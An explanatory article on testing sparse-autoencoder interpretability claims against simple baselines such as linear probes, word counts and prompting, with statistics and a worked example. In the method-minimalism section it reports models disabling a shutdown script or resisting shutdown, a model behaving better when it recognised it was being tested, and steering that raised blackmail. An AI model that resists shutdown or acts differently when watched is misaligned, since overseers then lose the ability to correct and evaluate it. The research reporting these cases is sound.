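# Simple baselines that mechanistic explanations of neural networks must outperform

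## What is being explained, and what counts as a simple method

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. Its findings, called mechanistic explanations, are claims about which internal parts or representations of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Researchers increasingly check these claims against baselines, which are methods for the same task that are simpler or need fewer resources. The more elaborate method ought to beat them.

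Suppose a researcher wants to detect when chatbot users are asking for help with something harmful. She applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a network's internal state into thousands of components, and finds one that is active on requests for bomb-making instructions and inactive on requests for recipes. This component may represent harmful intent, but it may only respond to words for weapons, and a program that counts words would also separate these requests. A colleague could reasonably ask whether an ordinary classifier trained on the same requests would do as well as the SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran essentially this comparison in 2025.

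### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers and adds them to a running total called the residual stream. All these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this literature, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers for each token at each layer.

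Studying a network one unit, or neuron, at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and look for concepts in directions instead. A direction w is a list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the dot product h·w, which measures how far the network's activations h point in that direction.

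The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to such a direction. On this view, h·w roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activations pushes the model's output towards the concept. Changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs is called steering. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that interact nonlinearly. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

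If concepts are directions, a network may represent far more of them than it has dimensions, which is the superposition hypothesis. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and the small overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would take part in many directions, but it is not the only possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

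### The sparse autoencoder and its labels

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, on the activations of the model under study. Its task is to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how much of each direction to use:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, which is the usual name for an entry in the dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

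x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary's directions, and c is another learned offset. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use 32 latents per dimension, which makes 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

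L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser code. Ideally, the penalty would be the number of non-zero latents, but that count does not respond to small changes in the weights, so it gives gradient-based training no signal. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' values instead. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also shrinks latents that should be strongly active. Some later designs avoid this, including the Top-k SAE, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

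This loss has no term for concepts or for what the model later does with its activations. A trained SAE's latents are numbered but unnamed, and another language model names them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron is active and writes a short description. It then predicts the neuron's activity on other passages from the description alone, and the description's score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

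*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied this to SAE latents, scoring each label by the correlation between the latent's predicted and real activity. Among the first five latents in one of the paper's dictionaries, a label about the letter W scored 0.55 and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A third label, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the latent.

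Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made labelling cheap, at about $200 per million latents. They record each latent's activity over 10 million tokens of text, then show a language model 40 short excerpts in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked. One resulting label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". To score a label, they test whether a language model can use it to tell excerpts that activate the latent from those that do not. Labels based only on the excerpts with the strongest activations tend to be specific and miss the weaker ones, while labels based on excerpts spread evenly across all strengths can be too broad to be informative.

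A label is thus a guess at what a sample of texts has in common. When OpenAI announced the 2023 work, it reported that the vast majority of its neuron descriptions scored poorly, and that even a high-scoring description captures only a correlation and could fail on out-of-distribution text, meaning text that differs in source or kind from the examples behind the description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates and little causal effect even for the most confident of these descriptions. Those results concern neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found SAE latents easier to describe, at least in the early layers, but a label such as "harmful intent" on a latent is still a hypothesis that has to be tested.

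### The simple methods

The competing methods are mostly older and easier to run. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights. Many later studies take their baselines from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for concept detection and steering.

To detect a concept by prompting, researchers ask a language model whether a text contains it. To steer a model by prompting, they put an instruction before the user's request. Wu and colleagues had a language model write this instruction from a description of the concept. Prompting needs no labelled examples or access to weights, and the only computation it adds is processing some extra text.

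Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns corrections to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-4 correction to a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix has 18,432 learned values, compared with about 5.3 million entries in the matrix itself. Both methods need example outputs and access to the weights. Full fine-tuning also takes so much computing time that Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 of their 500 concepts.

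A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. Training adjusts a direction w so that h·w, where h is the activation vector, is high for positive examples and low for negative ones once mapped to a value between 0 and 1. Difference-in-means computes w without training, by subtracting the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. With either direction, h·w detects the concept, and replacing h with h + αw steers the model with strength α. Both methods need labels and access to activations, but very little computing. The labels can be cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half positive and half negative, which a language model generated for less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept.

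A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs in a text and fits a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the counts. It needs labeled texts and very little computing, and it doesn't use the network. If it does well, the positive and negative texts differ in vocabulary, and a detector that reads the network's activations may be picking up the same difference.

A behavioural surrogate is a model that predicts another model's behaviour from its inputs and past outputs, without access to its weights or other internals. It can be a small statistical model fitted to a log of prompts and answers, or a language model that predicts the next output from transcripts.

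By comparison, an SAE takes a lot of computation to train. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each of theirs, although researchers can download finished SAEs for some open models. Training an SAE requires no labels, but using it for a particular task often does. An SAE probe, for example, is a classifier whose inputs are one or more latents, which somebody has to choose. In one variant, Wu and colleagues choose by computing every latent's AUROC on the same 144 labelled examples and keeping the best. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The advantage of training without labels is therefore clearest when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for, a case where a linear probe is no use.

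### Why the comparison is needed

Baselines matter more because researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary directly, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Smith and colleagues are unsure that such "true concepts" exist. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that would show whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they read latents by hand, checked how often latents fired, measured reconstruction error, and built toy models whose features they knew. Reconstruction and sparsity became the usual measures in later work, partly because anyone can compute them.

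Neither measure shows that the dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues showed this using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made each data point by adding up about 20 of them, and trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained roughly two thirds of the variance, which would normally pass as decent reconstruction, but they recovered almost none of the directions. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, Top-k, recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. When some directions were far more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in practice, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

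The toy problem is harder than the real one in at least one respect, because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304. But in the toy problem, the same reconstruction score occurred with very different rates of recovery, so the score can't serve as evidence that a dictionary is true. For real activations, Barez and colleagues report another reason for doubt, which is that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

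Reconstruction and sparsity also don't show that an SAE is useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs are a real advance, they should at least compete with well-built baselines on some tasks that can be defined without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests is one such task, because scoring it requires labelled requests but no list of true features. Interpreting the score requires a baseline, since a latent's AUROC of 0.95 would be much less impressive if word counts reached 0.94. Researchers can also run a random control, which repeats the analysis on a randomised network, label set or dictionary to see what score arises without the claimed structure.

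The work on SAEs and their baselines has moved quickly. Bills and colleagues published their automatic labelling method in May 2023, and the SAE papers by Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues followed that September and October. During 2024 AI companies trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and in October Paulo and colleagues released their labelling pipeline. *AxBench* came out in January 2025 and the Google DeepMind study in March. In June *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argued for using SAEs to find concepts that nobody had listed in advance. Korznikov and colleagues proposed their random controls in February 2026. In May *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted *AxBench*, and in November the survey by Barez and colleagues recommended comparing SAE features against various baselines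 wherever safety depends on those features.

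## Turning a claimed explanation into a test with a fair baseline

To test the claim "this latent represents harmful intent", a researcher must first state what it predicts. It might predict that the latent is active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones, that raising its activation makes the model refuse more often, or that its activity can be used to predict refusals on prompts the researcher has not yet tried. Each prediction needs its own test, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

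*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, recommends stating the result without interpretability terms. Suppose a latent affects a model's output, and the texts that activate it suggest that it represents awareness of being evaluated. Nanda and colleagues consider this worse evidence than finding that the model blackmails people more often when steered with a vector built from prompts about evaluation. Someone who has never heard of latents can check the second result.

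### What the explanation lets someone do

Most explanations are claimed to be useful in one of five ways. The table pairs each use with the simplest alternatives that a competent engineer with no interest in interpretability would take seriously. Every comparison should also include the even simpler baseline of always guessing the most common answer, though beating it proves little.

| Use | Example of a claim | Cheapest serious rival | What to compare |
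|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a property | A latent marks harmful requests | Word counts, then a linear probe on the same activations | AUROC on texts from another source |
| Change behaviour | Adding a direction makes answers more cautious | An instruction in the prompt, then difference-in-means or fine-tuning | Size of the change, and damage to the rest of the answer |
| Remove something | Switching off certain latents stops a classifier relying on gender | Deleting the telltale words from the input, then fine-tuning | How much of the target remains, and which other abilities suffer |
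| Predict behaviour on new inputs | The model refuses whenever a latent passes a threshold | A behavioural surrogate, or a language model that sees only the text | Accuracy on new kinds of prompt |
| Find an unknown problem | Reading latents reveals a goal that training has hidden in the model | Reading transcripts and searching the training data | Whether investigators who don't know the answer find it, and at what cost |

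The same tool can suit one row and not another. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda reports that SAEs did well when his team had no hypothesis about a model's behaviour, but did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the team already knew which concept to detect or manipulate. A test that supplies the concept and labels therefore provides little evidence about a claim in the last row.

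One good way to build a fair baseline is to take the method under test and remove only its access to internals. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this for two methods in which a language model reads another model's activations and answers questions about them. The questions concerned facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. The baseline gave the answering model only the input text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline's average accuracy was 0.64, while the two activation-reading methods averaged 0.64 and 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, against 0.61 and 0.27. Reading activations helped on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 with Llama). Overall, though, success on these questions doesn't show that a method reveals anything about the model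 beyond what the input text provides.

A test can also fail to follow from the claim. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised this objection to the Google DeepMind study of harmful requests, which asked whether a classifier built on a few SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. Marks expects that even a perfect SAE might not beat the probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He would accept a version in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones to include. One of the study's researchers replied that the result still counts against SAEs if the justification for them is practical. Both points hold, because the experiment is a fair test of whether SAEs make better detectors but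 is much less informative about whether this SAE has found the model's concepts.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should have the same labels. *TaxoSAE* (2026) compares a new design with ordinary SAEs. It trains them all on the same activations, uses labels to select latents from the ordinary SAEs, and allows every method one latent per concept. Selecting latents with labels, as one variant in *AxBench* does, makes a method supervised, so the fair comparison is with a probe trained on the same examples. If the probe has a thousand labels and the latent was chosen from its description alone, part of the probe's lead comes from the labels, and that lead should shrink as the researcher removes them.

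A latent's score on the examples used to choose it is not a fair measure of how good it is. Suppose an SAE's 73,728 latents contained only independent random noise. On 72 positive and 72 negative examples, their AUROCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the best would reach about 0.70 by luck. On fresh examples, that latent would score about 0.5. A steep drop from the selection score to the held-out score is the usual sign of this mistake. Choosing among many layers or SAEs also inflates the selection score.

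*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a practitioner's other methods improves results on 113 classification tasks. For each task, the practitioner would pick the method with the best AUROC on validation data, and only that method's score on separate test data counts. The researchers ran this procedure with five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes added, and took the change in test score as the SAEs' contribution. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

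Even this design includes choices that favour one method over the other. The researchers used layer 20 throughout because the baselines performed best there, which may favour the baselines. But they narrowed down the SAEs using average test scores, which favours the SAEs. The procedure also assumes that validation data resemble test data. When the researchers broke this assumption by corrupting the labels or changing the kind of text, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

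Equal tuning effort is harder to judge than equal data. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 10 settings for each method, but their results also depended on how much of the prompt the SAE probes read. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had been reading only the last token. When they gave their SAE probes the whole prompt too, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

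The baseline in that comparison still used only the last token. The Anthropic team had given its baseline the whole prompt by taking the highest value of each raw activation, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly. A single activation seldom has a meaning of its own, so its maximum isn't very informative. They built a probe that learns two directions, one to weight each token and one to score it. Against this baseline, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Applying the same procedure to both methods can therefore be unfair, and a win that shrinks this much when someone improves the baseline was partly due to how little effort had gone into the baseline.

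When an SAE is the baseline, it should be tuned with the same effort. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes a search through 252 trained SAEs and 2,520 saved checkpoints for the ones to compare with a new method. This is serious tuning, but each SAE had only 100 latents, to match the new method's size, and the small dictionaries made training less stable. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because the training data contained no replies from the chat model. They continued training the SAEs on such replies, which improved the SAE probes, but the probes still performed worse than the linear probe.

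Accuracy scores don't include the time and money a method takes, so researchers have to report these separately. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours to train one SAE, which is less than a minute and a half per concept if 500 concepts share it. If the SAE is used for only one concept, the comparison is between the full 12 hours and the seconds a linear probe takes. Labelling all 73,728 latents would add about $15 at the rate Paulo and colleagues reported. If a suitable SAE can be downloaded, the extra time and money may be close to zero. It makes sense to report the totals both from scratch and with existing tools, along with the hours people spent reading latents.

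Held-out data should come from another source, because a random split of one dataset leaves the same accidental patterns in both parts. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a single latent could detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Its AUROC was 0.99 on held-out English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent had been labeled as identifying mentions of living rooms, but it did not respond to the French phrase.

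Smith and colleagues found a different unintended pattern in their data. Their harmless prompts included questions, while their harmful ones were all instructions, so a latent for question marks separated the two groups well. They discovered this by inspecting latents, and removing such differences helped both the linear probe and the SAE probes. For the final test, they used other datasets and two jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. If two methods both score almost perfectly on familiar data but very differently on new data, the familiar data were too easy to distinguish them.

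Goodfire, a company that develops SAEs, argues that most evaluations use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may understate how useful SAEs are in practice. This is a good reason to test on messier data. The criticism applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, whom Goodfire cites, because they also tested with scarce data, wrong labels and changed text. But their test with changed text covered only eight datasets.

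The last choice is how to decide whether a difference is more than luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same reasoning applies to a method and its baseline. If the average scores of methods A and B have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and their scores on individual questions have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is:

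SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

The same questions are usually hard for both methods, so r is positive and pairing makes the comparison more precise. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. An analysis that ignores the pairing can therefore miss a real difference. Treating related questions as independent can understate the standard error and make chance differences look real. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups and 0.44 points without doing so. Ten paraphrases of one prompt also form a group of related questions.

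The more methods a study compares, the more likely it is that some pair will differ by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to any number of models. SAE scores also vary with the random starting point of training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines this variation in SAEBench, a common set of SAE tests. If retraining the same SAE can change its score by two points, a one-point lead is weak evidence of a better method.

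### Whether a linear probe is interpretability

If a linear probe beats an SAE, the result may count against interpretability in general or only against SAEs, depending on whether the probe is itself an interpretability method. Goodfire lists linear probes among interpretability approaches, but Marks disagrees in most cases. He counts a probe as a non-interpretability baseline when researchers use only its classifications and not the direction it learned. By this criterion, a probe used only to flag harmful requests is an ordinary classifier that takes activations as input.

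The same kind of probe can also help with explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one to tell AI-written text from human text, then ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most to punctuation, which pointed to a flaw in the training dataset, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Marks says this use of a probe is arguably an interpretability technique.

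Nanda and colleagues similarly reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for work that uses a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. They call other uses of internals, such as monitoring probes, "model internals". Marks thinks the distinction affects how much losing to a baseline should count against interpretability as a whole. For the test itself, the information each method has matters more. A study of a latent needs both a word-count baseline, which measures how much of a result the text alone can produce, and a linear probe, which measures how much can be obtained from the activations without the proposed explanation.

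### Simplest methods first

In Google DeepMind's essay, Nanda and colleagues use baselines to set the order of work, an approach they call method minimalism. They recommend that researchers start with the simplest methods that might solve the task, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and add complexity or invent a new method only after these have failed. They suggest spending a few days on the simple methods.

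Its main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems in a command-line environment. The instructions said that the model would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script in the environment, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which seemed confused because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

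The changed prompt was a real test because a model trying to avoid shutdown might have ignored it. But the result applies only to this model and setting. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

The rule doesn't always lead to black-box methods. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at first, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. More realistic tests, the obvious alternative, are hard to build for a model that can detect artificial text. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

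Whether a method counts as simple also depends on what a team already has. Nanda and colleagues would treat an elaborate method as a standard tool for anyone who has it trained and ready to run, and they welcome complex methods that demonstrably work better. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published the same month, objects to judging research by its immediate value and argues that a mechanistic understanding can make it much easier to work out what is going on. That is a reason to keep studying mechanisms after a prompt has solved the practical problem, but anyone who claims a practical advantage for a mechanistic method still needs to compare it with the prompt.

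### A worked example

Suppose a researcher claims that a chat model refuses a request whenever a "harmful intent" latent passes a threshold. She fixes the threshold on one set of prompts and tests the claim on 1,000 others, of which the model refuses 300. She compares her explanation with a constant guess, a bag-of-words classifier and a behavioural surrogate fitted to the model's past answers.

| Predictor | Correct out of 1,000 | Errors |
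|---|---|---|
| Always "complies" | 700 (70%) | 300 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 840 (84%) | 160 |
| Behavioural surrogate | 910 (91%) | 90 |
| Explanation | 920 (92%) | 80 |

The constant guess makes 300 errors. Word counts reduce that to 160, the surrogate reduces it to 90 without using the model's internals, and the explanation reduces it to 80. The explanation makes 220 fewer errors than the constant guess, but its own contribution is only the 10 errors it removes beyond the surrogate.

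To see whether those 10 could be luck, she looks at the prompts on which the two best predictors differ. Both are right on 875 prompts and both are wrong on 45, and these say nothing about which is better. The explanation alone is right on 45 prompts, and the surrogate alone on 35. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues also used for their comparisons, asks how surprising such a split would be if each predictor were equally likely to win a disagreement:

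(45 − 35)² / (45 + 35) = 100/80 = 1.25

This gives p ≈ 0.26, so two equally good predictors would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. This doesn't establish that the two are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to +2.8 percentage points. If the true difference is one point and the predictors disagree as often as they did here, she would need about 6,300 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

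She then tries 200 prompts of a new kind, chosen before she saw any results. They are harmful and harmless requests written as scenes from a novel. The surrogate gets 120 right (60%) and the explanation 170 (85%), so the errors fall from 80 to 30. She has to recalculate the constant guess's score, because if the model had refused only 30 of these prompts, always guessing "complies" would also have scored 170. Suppose it refused 100, so the constant guess scores 100.

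This time luck is not a plausible explanation. The totals imply that the two predictors disagreed on at most 110 prompts, so McNemar's statistic is at least 50²/110, or about 22.7, and p is below 0.00001.

She has now shown that her explanation predicts this model's refusals much better than this surrogate does on requests written as fiction, but she has no good evidence of an advantage on the original kind of prompt. Her result on two hundred prompts of one new kind is also weak evidence about other kinds, such as requests in another language. Her explanation uses the model's activations and the surrogate does not, so the new result may only show that activations are useful. A linear probe trained on the same labelled prompts would be the next baseline to try. If the probe also gets about 170 right, the activations contain information that the surrogate lacked, but the test gives no reason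 to prefer her account of the latent to an ordinary classifier.

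## Detecting a concept: linear probes and word counts against sparse autoencoders

There was a good argument that SAE probes would detect concepts better than ordinary linear probes. It starts from three things a classifier can learn from labelled examples, which Smith and colleagues call noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a coincidence in the training examples that disappears in new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but not elsewhere. In Smith and colleagues' data, for example, question marks appeared only in the harmless prompts. True signal holds everywhere. More training data removes noise but not spurious correlations.

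A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B can put weight on any of about 3,500 activations, which gives it many ways to fit an accidental pattern. An SAE probe with 16 latents has far fewer. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, a classifier limited to them should ignore formatting and work better on unfamiliar texts. But an SAE loses some information when it encodes an activation vector, so researchers expected linear probes to do at least as well when there was plenty of clean data. They hoped SAE probes would do better when labels were scarce or wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

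### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Some involve a simple fact, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others involve a judgment most people would find hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

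To build an SAE probe, they averaged each latent's activation over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. The rival methods, which all used raw activations, were logistic regression with and without first compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

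| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Best method by validation score, with and without SAE probes available | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Same | No meaningful gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any share |
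| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated, harder or otherwise altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

In the first two conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on as many as 40 datasets, but choosing it did not improve test performance on average.

The researchers used the shifted data to test the original argument directly. If SAE probes failed on this data because some of their latents had picked up accidental patterns, removing those latents should help. The researchers took probes with eight latents, had a language model describe each latent, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a test of logical entailment. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift. On a third task, the researchers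 concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

So the main problem was that the latents were narrower than their descriptions suggested, not that the classifier had learned accidental patterns. For example, the "living room" latent responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any of 15 translations. A classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents is only as general as those latents, while a linear probe can use other directions when one stops working.

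Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly better probe performance, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues say that their early conclusions in favour of SAEs no longer held once they used proper baselines. After a two-week project on more than 60 datasets, the two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, had reported that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools. SAE probes had won 27% of the comparisons across datasets and training-set sizes, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, they had won on about 40% of datasets. But a win rate doesn't show that an extra method helps. The SAE probes also had their heaviest losses when examples were few, so a researcher benefits only if she can tell beforehand which datasets suit them, and the later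 test on validation scores suggests that she can't.

One result still favoured sparse autoencoders. About a quarter of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset appear to be wrong. A single latent and a logistic regression were about equally accurate overall when scored against corrected labels, but the latent did considerably better on the sentences that had been mislabelled.

A researcher with very few positive examples can also improve a probe by training it on every available negative, which is simpler than using an SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonest answers). Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty.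 Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model added 0.026 on spam. Increasing the number of positives by a factor of 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit the language model's style.

### Detecting harmful requests

The Google DeepMind study focused on one safety-relevant concept, harmful intent in a user's request. Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which included the unseen jailbreaks. They also placed alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text, so that a detector could not succeed by reacting to vocabulary alone.

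The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit even the training data properly. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, but it was distinctly worse out of distribution, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

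The linear probe was so close to perfect that SAE probes could only match it or do worse. Their worse performance is still informative because it occurred on unfamiliar data, where the argument for SAE probes was strongest.

Smith and colleagues suspect that several problems combined. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case a small set of latents would fail even if the SAE were perfect. What counts as harmful intent also depends on the labeller's judgement, although the linear probe's success would be surprising if the concept were very vague. The model may have the right concepts, but the SAE may have learned them badly or missed some. The dictionary may also contain latents for spurious patterns, and nothing in the method steers a sparse probe towards the meaningful ones. The team had already cleaned the data of the spurious patterns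 it could find, so spurious patterns probably don't explain the whole gap.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of the information an SAE loses by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This probe can use every direction, so sparsity does not limit it. On familiar data, its AUROC was less than 0.003 below that of the ordinary probe. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the one trained further on chat data. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly on new kinds of prompts.

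Artificial data help test whether SAEs do worse than probes because the concepts are ill-defined. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on activations made from known features, so every target is known to exist. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting individual features. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found; 1 is perfect.) Logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Ill-defined concepts can't explain this gap, although logistic regression had the advantage of more than a million labelled activations.

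*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes SAEs' failures to the encoder. An SAE computes all its latents in one quick step, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input. In a toy problem with more concepts than dimensions, sparse coding recovered the concepts and the SAE did not. Linear probes trained on examples that combined concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3 also failed when tested on the new combination of 1 and 3. The linear probe's success on harmful requests may therefore not carry over to every kind of shift. It is much harder to establish whether sparse coding would make a better detector in a real language model, because nobody knows the model's true concepts.

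The DeepMind team deprioritized SAE research after this study. The team did not consider the result sufficient reason to do so on its own, and also cited parallel negative findings on probing, steering and removing knowledge.

### What word counts show about AxBench

AxBench covers many more concepts than harmful intent, which SAEs might just happen to be bad at detecting. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of that layer's SAE latents. This should favour the SAEs, since each concept is supposed to have its own latent.

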